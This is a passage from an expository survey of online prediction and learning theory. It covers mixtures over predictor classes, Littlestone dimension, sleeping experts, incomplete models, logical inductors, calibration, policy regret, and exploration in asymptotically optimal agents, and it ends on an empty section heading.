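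The theorem applies even to the class of all fixed strings whose share of 1s tends to 1/3. Each string, used as a predictor, assigns probability 1 to each of its own bits, so it has an infinite loss on every other string. Forecasting a 1 with probability 1/3 in every round achieves the minimax loss of h(1/3) ≈ 0.918, and so does a mixture of countably many of these strings. For each of the lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, the mixture contains strings that cover the possible beginnings of that length. When the data rule out the strings chosen for one length, the mixture relies on those chosen for greater lengths. However, the proof starts from a good predictor ρ, so it does not help an agent that has yet to find one.

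Minimax optimality is also a weak standard when V is above zero. An agent can always give half its weight to one source on which it does badly. Its loss per round on that source then falls to zero, while its total loss on any other source rises by at most one bit. So every minimax agent is dominated by another agent.

Optimising for each number of rounds separately can be even worse. For example, among infinite strings that are all 0s from some point on, the first n bits can be anything, so always forecasting 1/2 is minimax for every fixed n, with a loss of n bits. But these strings can be listed, and a mixture over the list has a bounded loss on each string.

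### Where every mixture fails

In the middle case too, if any agent succeeds, some mixture of countably many members of the class succeeds. Ryabko suspected in 2010 that this result fails in the non-realizable case, and *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) confirms it with a counterexample.

The data in the counterexample can contain three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. The class has one forecaster for each string x of 0s and 1s whose share of 1s tends to 1/3 at a certain minimum speed. As long as the data match x, the forecaster gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and 0 a probability of 2/3. After the first mismatch, it predicts a 2 with certainty in every round. If the data follow x throughout, it loses 0.918 bits per round on average.

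An agent can easily match this class by mixing the forecaster that always assigns probability 1/3 to the symbol 1 with forecasters for strings that are all 2s from some point on. It then loses 0.918 bits per round on every x, apart from a constant.

But no mixture over the class itself can do this. After n rounds of x, the only members left are those whose strings begin with the same n bits. There are about 2^(0.918n) possible beginnings, so on average each can get only about 2^(−0.918n) of the prior weight. The mixture therefore loses another 0.918 bits per round on top of the 0.918 that the remaining members lose themselves. The total is about 1.84 bits per round, compared with 1.58 for giving all three symbols equal probabilities.

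In the realizable case, a member's advantage over ρ compensates for its small weight, but here the member for x is no better on x than the agent that ignores the class, so nothing compensates. Ryabko argues, without a formal proof, that other ways of combining the members fail for the same reason. The problem arises only for uncountable classes, and the finite-memory sources show that some uncountable classes avoid it. Ryabko knows of no general test for whether a class has this problem.

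### The Littlestone dimension

An agent that gives unequal weights to an infinite list of predictors may need far more rounds to match some of them than others. A uniform bound holds against every predictor after the same number of rounds. For 0-1 loss, whether an infinite class allows such a bound depends on its Littlestone dimension, a number that the computer scientist Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988.

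In Littlestone's game, the opponent begins each round with a question, to which every predictor has a fixed answer of 0 or 1. The agent guesses, and then the correct answer appears. Suppose the questions are whole numbers, and predictor k answers 1 to k and all larger numbers and 0 to all smaller ones. The first four predictors form this tree:

- Ask about 2.
  - If the answer is 0, ask about 3.
    - If the answer is 0, predictor 4 was right both times.
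    - If the answer is 1, predictor 3 was right both times.
  - If the answer is 1, ask about 1.
    - If the answer is 0, predictor 2 was right both times.
    - If the answer is 1, predictor 1 was right both times.

The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which the opponent can choose either answer at each step and some predictor in the class will still have been right throughout. The dimension here is 2. A tree of depth d needs 2^d different predictors, so a class of N predictors has a dimension of at most log₂ N. An infinite class can still have a small dimension. If predictor k instead answers 1 only to the number k, the dimension is 1, because an answer of 1 leaves just one predictor.

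If the dimension is d and some predictor is perfect, an agent can limit its errors to at most d. It keeps only the predictors that have always been right, splits them by their answer to the next question, and guesses the answer of the group with the higher dimension. Each error then lowers the dimension of the remaining predictors by at least 1. If both groups had dimension d, putting the question on top of their two trees of depth d would give a tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible for a set of dimension d.

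In 2009, Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz extended this to classes without a perfect predictor. Their agent applies exponential weights to many copies of the method, each of which reverses its guesses in a different set of at most d rounds. The method would err in at most d rounds if the best predictor's answers were all correct, so the copy that reverses exactly those guesses matches the best predictor. For d = 1 and T rounds, there are T + 1 copies, so the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 215 errors, even if the class is infinite.

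If the dimension is infinite, no useful uniform bound exists. The opponent can take a tree of depth T and choose each answer by flipping a fair coin, so the agent makes T/2 errors on average while some predictor makes none. The full class of predictors k = 1, 2, 3, ... from the tree has infinite dimension, but an agent can still have sublinear regret against each predictor by weighting them unequally.

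In the bit-prediction game, the question is the string of past bits, so the opponent cannot choose it freely. A finite dimension still guarantees a uniform bound, but a class with infinite dimension may have one too. For example, if the numbers arrive in order, predictor k guesses 0 before round k and 1 from then on. In T rounds, these infinitely many predictors produce only T + 1 different strings of guesses, so exponential weights again has a regret of at most 215 errors in 10,000 rounds.

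### What a larger class costs

Ryabko recommends a class large enough to contain the actual source, even if the minimax loss is then positive, because otherwise every mixture over the class may be useless. For example, if the data alternate between blocks of 100 0s and blocks of 100 1s, an agent with tiny regret against the best constant forecaster still loses about 10,000 bits in 10,000 rounds, the same as if it gave each bit a probability of 1/2. An agent that allows for changes of bias in 1% of the rounds loses at most about 1,240 bits.

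But the second agent's guarantee of 0.124 bits per round does not improve with more data, and it weakens if the class allows more frequent changes. If the bias can change in half of the rounds, the minimax loss is already 1, no better than always forecasting 1/2.

Under log loss, an agent can avoid part of this trade-off by giving half of its weight to a predictor for the small class and half to one for the large class. It then loses at most one bit more than either predictor. With unequal weights, this works for any list of classes, and Boris Ryabko's predictor uses it to cover every memory length. Mixing cannot work for the class of all stationary forecasters, because every string is predicted by some forecaster in that class.

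## Sequences that are predictable only in part

The guarantees so far limit a predictor's total loss over all rounds. Now suppose the string comes in pairs,

11 00 00 11 00 11 11 ...

in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. An opponent may choose the odd bits, and perhaps no program can produce them. Yet anyone who notices the pattern can predict half of the string perfectly. An agent that tosses a coin in odd rounds and copies the last bit in even rounds expects to be wrong in a quarter of all rounds. If the odd bits are fair coin flips, no agent can do better.

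A small total loss does not guarantee good predictions of the even bits. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 1/2 to each odd bit and probability 1 to each even bit repeating the bit before it. It loses n/2 bits in n rounds and has a short program, so Solomonoff's mixture of all computable forecasters loses at most n/2 bits plus a constant. If the mixture lost 1 bit in every odd round, it could lose at most the constant on all the even rounds combined. But if it lost only 0.9 bits per odd round, this bound would allow it to lose 0.1 bits in every even round. Comparing the mixture with a computable forecaster that does equally well on the odd bits would rule this out. But the mixture is not computable, so it might predict the odd bits better than any computable forecaster does.

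### Rules that may abstain

For a short list of rules, there is a simple solution. Each rule can forecast the next bit or abstain, and the agent treats a rule that abstains as if it agreed with the agent's own forecast. In each round, the agent:

1. averages the forecasts of the rules that don't abstain, using their current weights;
2. observes the bit;
3. multiplies the weight of each of these rules by the probability the rule gave to the bit, divided by the probability the agent gave to it.

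The other weights stay the same, and the total weight never changes. If the weights add up to 1, no rule's weight can exceed 1. It follows that, over the rounds in which a rule makes a forecast, the agent's log loss is at most

(the rule's log loss) + log₂(1/w),

where w is the rule's starting weight. The agent's loss in the other rounds does not matter. Learning theory calls such rules "sleeping experts".

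Suppose there are two rules, each with weight 1/2. One always forecasts 1/2. The other is certain of a repeat in even rounds and abstains in odd rounds. On a paired string, the agent forecasts 1/2 in every odd round, and its probabilities for the actual bits in even rounds are

3/4, 5/6, 9/10, 17/18, ...

Its total loss on the even bits never reaches 1 bit, whatever the odd bits are.

This method needs a list of rules that a program can run, so it cannot cover all computable rules.

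### Does Solomonoff's mixture learn the repeated bits?

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) answered this question, which Hutter had posed and experts had failed to settle for six years. The practical motivation was online classification. For example, an agent sees an image of a character, guesses which character it is, and then learns the answer. The link between images and characters may be fairly simple even if no computable source generates the images.

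The answer depends on how the mixture treats programs that get stuck. Recall that M(x) is the probability that a random program's output begins with x. Some of these programs never print another bit, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Suppose M(x) = 0.010, M(x1) = 0.006 and M(x0) = 0.001. The unnormalised forecasts are then 0.6 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0, with 0.3 left over for the possibility that the string ends. Solomonoff's normalised version rescales the two forecasts so that they add up to 1:

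M_norm(1 | x) = M(x1) / ( M(x0) + M(x1) ),

which is about 0.86 in this example.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version learns every computable partial pattern. Suppose a computable rule, for every string of past bits, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule predicts infinitely many bits of the actual sequence and is always right, the probabilities that the normalised version assigns to those bits tend to 1, whatever the other bits are.

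The proof considers programs that would print a bit different from the one specified by f. Because f is computable, we can stop each program at the first bit that contradicts f, so that it prints a single finite string and halts. The probability that M gives to the history followed by the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times the probability that a random program prints exactly that string and halts. Replacing the wrong bit with the right one changes the probability of printing exactly the string and halting by at most a constant factor. By a result of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, the probability of printing exactly the first n bits of a sequence and halting becomes negligible compared with the probability of printing those bits and perhaps more. The probability that M gives to the wrong bit, given the history, therefore tends to zero.

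The unnormalised version can fail even on a paired string. To construct an example, we pick a number n and start with an empty string. Whenever estimates of M show that the current string followed by some bit has a probability above 2^(−n), we add the opposite bit. Each step reduces the string's probability by more than 2^(−n), so the process ends after fewer than 2^n steps. The finished string followed by either bit then has a probability of at most 2^(−n). The finished string itself has a probability of at least about 1/n², because a program that contains n can carry out the same steps. For n = 30, the forecasts for the two possible next bits therefore add up to at most about two millionths, apart from a constant factor. Nearly all of the string's probability comes from programs that output it and then get stuck.

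Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for increasing n and write every bit twice. On the resulting sequence, the unnormalised forecast for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. They found this surprising because other results about the mixture's predictions do not depend on normalisation.

Normalising matters less if the agent only has to name a bit, because it divides both forecasts by the same number and so never changes which bit is more likely. An agent that guesses the likelier bit eventually gets every even bit right with either version. Under log loss, the unnormalised version can keep losing a noticeable amount on even bits, though perhaps only in rare rounds.

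The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total probability given to wrong bits, over all rounds in which f specifies a bit, is at most proportional to the length of f's program. They also left open whether the normalised mixture learns random patterns, such as one in which each even-numbered bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9.

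A third question is whether the theorem holds for rules that may run forever without predicting a bit or abstaining. For example, let bit n be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. A rule can run that program and predict 1 if it halts, but if the program never halts, the rule never gives an answer. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for such rules.

### A rival that copies the mixture

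The trick for rules that abstain suggests a different proof, which compares the mixture with a predictor that copies its forecasts in odd rounds and assigns probability 1 to a repeat in even rounds. The two have the same loss in odd rounds, so the bound on the mixture's regret limits its loss in even rounds alone. But the bound applies only if this predictor belongs to the class that the mixture averages over. The ordinary mixture is not computable, so a predictor that copies it may not be computable either.

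Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, makes the argument work for a different class, programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The oracle answers whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, outputs a 1 with more than a given probability. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong, so the oracle gives random answers in borderline cases. A mixture over this class belongs to the class, and so does every rival that a program can compute from the mixture's forecasts.

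The result covers more than rules that name a bit. Before each round, a computable rule gives a range for the probability of a 1. It can require a particular bit by giving the range from 1 to 1 or from 0 to 0, and it can abstain by giving the range from 0 to 1. Let d_t be the distance from the mixture's forecast in round t to the range, or zero if the forecast is inside it. For every source that respects the ranges,

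expected sum of d_t² over all rounds ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × (K + C),

where K is the length of the program for the ranges and C is a constant. If K is 100 and we ignore C, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,470. Kusum also proves a version for events that involve the next m bits.

This settles the question about random patterns for the mixture with a reflective oracle, but the question remains open for the ordinary mixture. The oracle is not computable. However, a program can produce estimates of a suitable oracle that converge to the right answers, although it can never determine how close they are.

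### Incomplete models

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, generalises partial patterns to incomplete models, which are convex sets of possible sources. A set is convex if, for any two sources in it, it also contains every source that picks one of them by tossing a coin, fair or biased. For the paired string, the set contains every source in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, however the source generates the odd-numbered bits.

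This setting lies between the realizable and non-realizable cases. Kosoy considers the realizable case unrealistic because it requires the world to be simpler than the agent.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, each a set of possible sources, some forecaster learns every true model on the list. If the actual source belongs to one of the sets, the forecasts converge to that set with probability 1, even if the source reacts to them. Several models can be true at once, such as one about even bits and another about every tenth bit.

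The method generalises the market of a logical inductor. Gamblers with limited budgets bet against the forecaster. Whenever the forecast lies outside a model's set, convexity guarantees a bet with a positive expected profit under every source in the set. If the forecaster gives a repeat a probability of 0.8, for example, a gambler can buy a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the bit repeats. The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers together make no profit whatever happens, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist. No single gambler can therefore make unlimited profits, so the price cannot keep returning to 80 cents for ever.

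Kosoy points out that the paired string is a case of sleeping experts if the agent forecasts only the next observation. Incomplete models can also describe only some properties of an observation. If the symbols are 0, 1, 2 and 3, one model might specify only that the next symbol is odd. Another might specify that each of three symbols always has a probability of at least 0.1, as it would if a faulty sensor gave a random reading 30% of the time. The forecasts also extend beyond the next observation. On a paired string, the forecast probability that the two bits match ten pairs from now also tends to 1. The agent cannot learn from the theorem how long any of this takes, and Kosoy leaves aside how much computation it needs.

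An agent with an incomplete model cannot simply maximise its expected payoff, because the model leaves some probabilities open. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected payoff across the sources in the set is highest. On the paired string under 0-1 loss, copying in even rounds guarantees a payoff of 1. In odd rounds, guessing 1 with probability q guarantees an expected payoff of only the smaller of q and 1 − q, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees 1/2. The guaranteed expected payoff therefore averages 3/4 per round.

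This worst-case rule can be very cautious. Suppose a model specifies only that the probability of a 1 is between 0.4 and 0.9. Guessing 1 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.4, while a coin toss guarantees 0.5, so the agent tosses a coin. If the true probability is 0.8, the agent averages 0.3 points less per round than it would by guessing 1. An agent that considered all values in the range equally likely would guess 1. With a narrower range, such as 0.7 to 0.9, an agent following the worst-case rule would also guess 1.

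### What a logical inductor learns about bits

A logical inductor assigns market prices to mathematical sentences, so it can predict bits that a slow program determines. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns patterns long before it could check the individual cases. If a program can generate a list of theorems s_1, s_2, ..., writing down s_n in time polynomial in n, then the price of s_n on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

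Suppose a very slow program produces a paired string, and let s_n be the sentence "bit 2n equals bit 2n − 1". These sentences are easy to write down, even if computing the nth pair takes 2^n days. If the price of s_n on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 5 cents. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price must tend to $1. A more general theorem implies that the difference between the prices of "bit 2n is 1" and "bit 2n − 1 is 1" on day n also tends to 0, even if nobody can compute either bit yet.

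The same theorem covers other partial patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues mention groups of seven sentences in which each group has exactly three true sentences. A logical inductor may be unable to tell which three are true, but it learns to give the seven sentences prices that add up to about 3.

When the market can find no pattern in the bits, a theorem about *pseudorandom* sequences applies. A sequence of sentences s_1, s_2, … is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p, both overall and on every subsequence that an efficient procedure can select in advance, even using past and current prices. The price of s_n on day n then tends to p. If it kept rising above p + 0.05, a trader could sell shares only on those days. A fraction p of these sentences would be true, so the trader would gain more than 5 cents per share on average.

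The standard example is a sequence of statements, each saying that a particular decimal digit of pi is a 7, where the digit positions grow as fast as the Ackermann function. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the statements' prices tend to 10 cents. If the odd bits of a paired string look like fair coin flips in this sense, their prices tend to 50 cents.

A stronger version of the theorem covers the earlier example, in which the sentences come in blocks of length 1, 10, 100 and so on, and those in each block are all true or all false. The share of true sentences never converges, so the list is not pseudorandom by the first definition. The stronger theorem tests only subsequences that place a limited weight on sentences that have no answer yet, so a long block cannot dominate the test just because its sentences share one answer. If the digits that decide the blocks are hard to predict,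 the prices tend to 50 cents.

Whether these prices converge is a separate question from whether the price of one sentence does. In a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, every row converges, but a forecaster of successive bits reads the diagonal, which contains the price of s_1 on day 1, of s_2 on day 2, and so on. For the digits of pi, the diagonal tends to 10 cents, while each row may stay near 10 cents for a very long time before it moves to 0 or $1. For 010101..., the diagonal never converges.

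If the axioms leave the bits completely open, the limits of the rows are themselves useful forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues represent the bits with new symbols that the axioms do not mention. They prove that the limiting prices give every finite string more than a fixed fraction of its probability under Solomonoff's mixture M. Their log loss on any string is therefore at most a constant above that of M. Here too, a program can approximate the limits but cannot compute how close the approximation is.

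### Calibration

One can also judge forecasts by comparing them with the observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every p, the share of 1s is about p in the rounds where the forecast was about p. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes a simple check that sorts the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and compares the share of 1s in each bin with the bin's midpoint.

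The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters are calibrated with probability 1 according to their own probabilities. The result does not cover strings to which they give probability zero. According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), Dawid and David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every string. The counterexample is again a string that contradicts every forecast, with a 1 after each forecast below 1/2 and a 0 after every other forecast. The share of 1s in each bin therefore differs from the forecasts by at least 1/2.

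Foster and Vohra solved the problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by randomising the forecasts. As with exponential weights, the opponent must not see the random choice in advance.

A simple method shows why this works. If some bin is unused, or its share of 1s lies within its limits, the agent makes a forecast from that bin. Otherwise, every bin has had either too many 1s or too few. The lowest bin cannot have had too few, and the highest cannot have had too many. So somewhere there are two neighbouring bins, say 0.6–0.7 and 0.7–0.8, of which the lower has had too many 1s and the upper too few. Let

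S = (1s in the lower bin) − 0.7 × (rounds in the lower bin),
D = 0.7 × (rounds in the upper bin) − (1s in the upper bin).

The agent uses the lower bin with probability D/(S + D) and the upper bin otherwise. If the next bit is 1, either S rises by 0.3 or D falls by 0.3. Apart from a term of less than 1, the expected change in S² + D² is

2 × 0.3 × (S × D − D × S) / (S + D) = 0.

If the next bit is 0, the same calculation with −0.7 in place of 0.3 also gives zero. So whatever the opponent does, the sum of the squared errors over all bins grows by at most 1 per round on average. After 10,000 rounds, the expected surplus or shortfall of 1s in any bin is at most 100, or 1% of the rounds. The error as a fraction of the number of rounds T shrinks like 1/√T. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that several randomised methods achieve this rate and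 prove that it is the best possible in general.

This agent never looks for patterns in the bits, so calibration is a doubtful test of knowledge. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* notes that a forecaster with no information can imitate an expert who knows the true process. It also offers a more positive reading, that the long-run behaviour of any source is predictable in this limited sense.

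Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the problem with rain on alternate days. One forecaster always predicts correctly with certainty, and another always forecasts 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast and outcome, are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" term that measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Since the second forecaster has no calibration error, its whole score comes from refinement.

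Forecasters can improve their calibration by making worse forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner whose 80% forecasts have come true less than 80% of the time. The reasoner can correct this by assigning 80% to some statements that are certainly true.

### Calibration on chosen rounds

Requiring a forecaster to be calibrated on certain subsequences as well solves part of the problem. On the sequence 010101..., a forecaster that always forecasts 1/2 is calibrated over all rounds but not over the even rounds, where every bit is 1.

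On the paired string, we can test an agent on the even rounds that follow a 1. Every bit in these rounds is a 1, so the average forecast must tend to 1. No forecast can exceed 1, so the share of these rounds with a forecast below, say, 0.9 must tend to zero. We can run the same test on the even rounds that follow a 0, and an agent that passes both tests must predict nearly all the even bits well.

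An agent can pass both tests by keeping three sets of bins: one for odd rounds, one for even rounds after a 0 and one for even rounds after a 1. In the last set, a single 1 puts any of the nine lower bins outside its limits, while the top bin always stays within them. After at most nine such rounds, the agent therefore always gives a repeat a probability of at least 0.9.

Someone still has to choose which subsequences to test. Testing every context of k bits requires 2^k sets of bins, each of which needs enough rounds to become accurate. The choice can use only information available before the bit appears, since nobody can be calibrated on "the rounds in which the bit is 1" without knowing the future. Within that restriction, the tests can depend on the forecasts as well as the bits. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes a series of papers, inspired by Foster and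 Vohra, whose randomised methods pass such tests on any sequence.

A logical inductor can be deterministic, so a string that contradicts its forecasts makes it fail a test with sharp bins. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by using only tests that change continuously with the price. For example, a test might give forecasts no weight up to 0.60, full weight from 0.61, and steadily rising weight in between. If each sentence in a list is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the prices can stay extremely close to 50 cents, sometimes just below and sometimes just above. A sharp test separates these two groups and finds large errors in both. A continuous test gives them almost the same weight, so the errors can cancel.

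The theorem on bias allows weights w_i between 0 and 1 that depend on the day and, continuously, on the prices, as long as an efficient procedure can compute them and they add up to infinity. The bias after n days is

Σ w_i × (price of s_i on day i − truth of s_i) / Σ w_i,

where the truth of s_i is 1 or 0. This always has zero as a limit point, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If it converges, it converges to zero. But on the blocks of length 1, 10, 100 and so on, it can be far from zero most of the time.

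The bias is sure to converge to zero if feedback arrives in time, that is, if an efficient program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next selected one must be priced. If checking s_n takes 2^n steps, for example, the theorem applies to the sentences for days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. In the ordinary bit-prediction game, feedback is immediate.

Kusum uses this immediate feedback to prove that the mixture with a reflective oracle passes continuous calibration tests on every sequence. If too many 1s kept following the mixture's forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, a rival that copied the mixture but raised those forecasts slightly would gain an unlimited advantage in log loss, which the mixture's regret bound rules out. The tests in this proof depend only on the forecast, not on the round, so always forecasting 1/2 on 010101... would pass them too. The mixture does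 better on that sequence because its regret bound also applies to a rival that alternates.

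## Decisions that change what happens later

When the bits form a fixed string, a guess doesn't affect later bits, so the agent can score every rival on the same bits. In most decisions, an action changes what the agent faces next, so the recorded rounds no longer show how a rival would have done.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each round. Left gives a reward of 0.25 immediately, while Right gives nothing in the current round but adds 0.5 to the next round's reward, whichever button the agent presses then. Always pressing Left earns 0.25 per round, while always pressing Right earns 0.5 in every round after the first.

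Always pressing Left gives lower ordinary regret than always pressing Right. If the agent always presses Right, every round after the first includes the bonus of 0.5, so pressing Left in that round would have given a reward of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Its regret therefore grows by 0.25 per round. An agent that always presses Left has no regret, because pressing Right in any one round would have given 0 instead of 0.25.

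### Policy regret

In ordinary regret, the rival makes its own choices but the environment keeps reacting to the agent's. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret*, in which the environment reacts to the rival. Let f_t(x_1, ..., x_t) be the loss in round t after the actions x_1 to x_t. If the agent's actions are x_1, x_2, ... and the rival's are y_1, y_2, ..., the rival's total loss is

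in ordinary regret: Σ f_t(x_1, ..., x_{t−1}, y_t)
in policy regret: Σ f_t(y_1, ..., y_{t−1}, y_t).

Each kind of regret is the agent's expected total loss minus the lowest expected total loss of any rival in the benchmark class. The two kinds are equal if each loss depends only on the current action, as in predicting a fixed string. The comparison in average decision theory is the same as in policy regret.

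An agent can have low ordinary regret just by lowering the scores of the alternatives it is compared with. In an example by Arora and colleagues, one action causes every action to lose a full point in the next round. An agent that keeps choosing it loses nearly every point it can, but its regret stays bounded because the alternatives lose just as much.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. The two-button game is a counterexample. An agent that presses Right in a share r of the rounds earns about 0.25 + 0.25r per round, so it matches "always Right" only if r approaches 1. But its ordinary regret is about 0.25r per round, which vanishes only if r approaches 0, so no agent can make both kinds of regret sublinear in this game.

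### Traps

No agent can keep its policy regret low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with a trap environment. If the agent takes the bad action in round 1, it loses a point in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it never loses anything.

With two actions, there is always one that the agent takes first with probability at least 1/2. If that action is the bad one, the agent expects to lose at least (T − 1)/2 points in T rounds, while always taking the other action loses nothing. The agent's ordinary regret is still zero, because both actions have the same loss in every round. Learning can't help, because the agent makes the only choice that matters before it has seen anything.

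Demski's condition of tail-dependence excludes such games. Arora and colleagues exclude them by limiting the environment's memory, so that a loss may depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. The agent can then divide the game into batches of τ rounds and repeat one action throughout each batch. An ordinary regret-minimising algorithm chooses the action and receives only the average loss of the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses no longer depend on earlier batches. If the algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret against constant actions is at most

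τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For the two buttons, m is 1. Arora and colleagues apply the result to EXP3, a relative of exponential weights for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took. With their choice of τ, a game of a million rounds has batches of about 47 rounds and a bound of about 43,000 points, or 4.3% of the number of rounds. For a billion rounds, the bound is 0.43%. In a batch of 47 presses of Right, at least 46 rounds give the bonus, so the algorithm can measure the value of pressing Right repeatedly.

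An opponent with unlimited memory can defeat EXP3 even without a trap. The opponent runs a copy of EXP3 on the agent's record and sets each action's loss to the probability that the copy gives it. An EXP3 agent ends up mixing the two actions evenly and loses half a point per round. An agent that always chose the same action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run, because the copy would learn to avoid that action.

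### Optimal from now on

Another approach is to forgive past mistakes and judge an agent only on what it can still achieve. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider environments in which the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history of actions. The agent discounts future rewards, for example by giving a reward k rounds ahead a weight proportional to 0.99^k. Let V_t be the weighted average of its rewards from round t on, and V*_t the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. For a given class of environments, an agent is

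- *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V*_t − V_t tends to zero in every environment in the class;
- *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of V*_t − V_t over the first n rounds tends to zero in every environment in the class.

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of rounds they affect tends to zero. Neither definition requires actions or payoffs to converge.

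V*_t is conditioned on the agent's own history, so permanent damage doesn't count against the agent. In the trap game, every agent is strongly optimal from round 2 on, even one that has just lost everything. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could count as optimal after leading itself into a "hell" it cannot escape. They see this as apparently unavoidable when learning in environments with irreversible mistakes.

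### How much exploration is enough?

Lattimore and Hutter prove that even by this forgiving standard, no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments, whichever computable discounting is used. Suppose there are two actions, Up, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and Down, which always gives 0. With the weights 0.99^k, an agent that is about to take Down 29 times in a row has a value of at most 0.374, while the optimal value is 0.5. A strongly optimal agent must therefore make no such runs after some round T.

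In a modified environment, the 29th consecutive Down and every later Down give a reward of 1 from round T on. The agent still receives the same rewards as before, so it acts the same way and never observes the new ones. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while switching permanently to Down would have a value of 0.99^28 ≈ 0.755.

An agent can be weakly optimal with these weights, but not if it is both computable and deterministic. A program could predict such an agent's actions and give a reward of 1 only for the opposite action, as with the string that contradicts every guess. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which is not computable, lists all computable deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In round k, with probability 1/k, it also starts a run of about log k random actions.

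This agent spends only around 100 of the first million rounds exploring. It eventually discovers the reward for 29 Downs, but its bursts of exploration are shorter than 29 actions until after the first trillion rounds. Even a burst of 29 actions has only one chance in 537 million of being all Downs. Later bursts are longer and so more likely to contain 29 Downs in a row, but the expected number of bursts in n rounds is only about ln n, so the discovery would typically take more than e^(10,000) rounds.

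Weak optimality can fail for a more far-sighted agent. If the reward in round k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the total weight from round t on belongs to rounds 2t and later. A hidden reward can then be worth finding even if reaching it takes t consecutive Downs starting in round t. To rule out such rewards, the agent would have to keep exploring, each time for as many rounds as it had already played, and this lowers its average value by an amount that does not shrink to zero.

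Hutter conjectured that AIXI, an agent that plans with a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments, was weakly optimal. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. An agent that considers a hidden reward improbable may always expect to do better by not searching for it, and so never learn that the reward exists.

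The impossibility of strong optimality depends on the agent being deterministic. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) points out that a random agent can explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring tends to zero. For example, it could explore with probability 1/t in round t. That rate would not be enough for the hidden reward, because 29 consecutive exploratory steps would almost surely happen only finitely often.

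Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more. It considers plans of every length m and follows each with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It decides in each round whether to continue a plan, since committing to long plans would keep lowering its value. As long as Inq gives the hidden reward a non-negligible probability, a plan to look for the reward remains informative, so Inq will eventually carry it out. They prove that Inq is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable random environments, provided its discounting does not become ever more far-sighted. Inq is not computable either.

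*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) studies a simpler way to explore. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The probability that its value falls short of the optimum by more than any given amount tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues note that this makes the agent weakly but not strongly optimal. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, its regret is sublinear.

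### The danger of trying everything

The assumption about recovery matters because exploration can lead the agent into a trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that asymptotically optimal agents must "try everything" infinitely often. As a result, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent eventually either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. The paper calls an agent in the second case "incapacitated", but notes that the word hardly suits a chess-playing agent that cannot destroy itself.

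The general theorem assumes that the agent can never be sure of near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that was sure of this could safely stop exploring. The result holds without this assumption for all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

In the ordinary bit-prediction game, each bit reveals the payoff of both guesses, so the agent can learn about a guess without making it. An agent that has to act to learn must either risk a trap or accept that it may never find a better policy.

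### Payoffs that depend on the agent's policy

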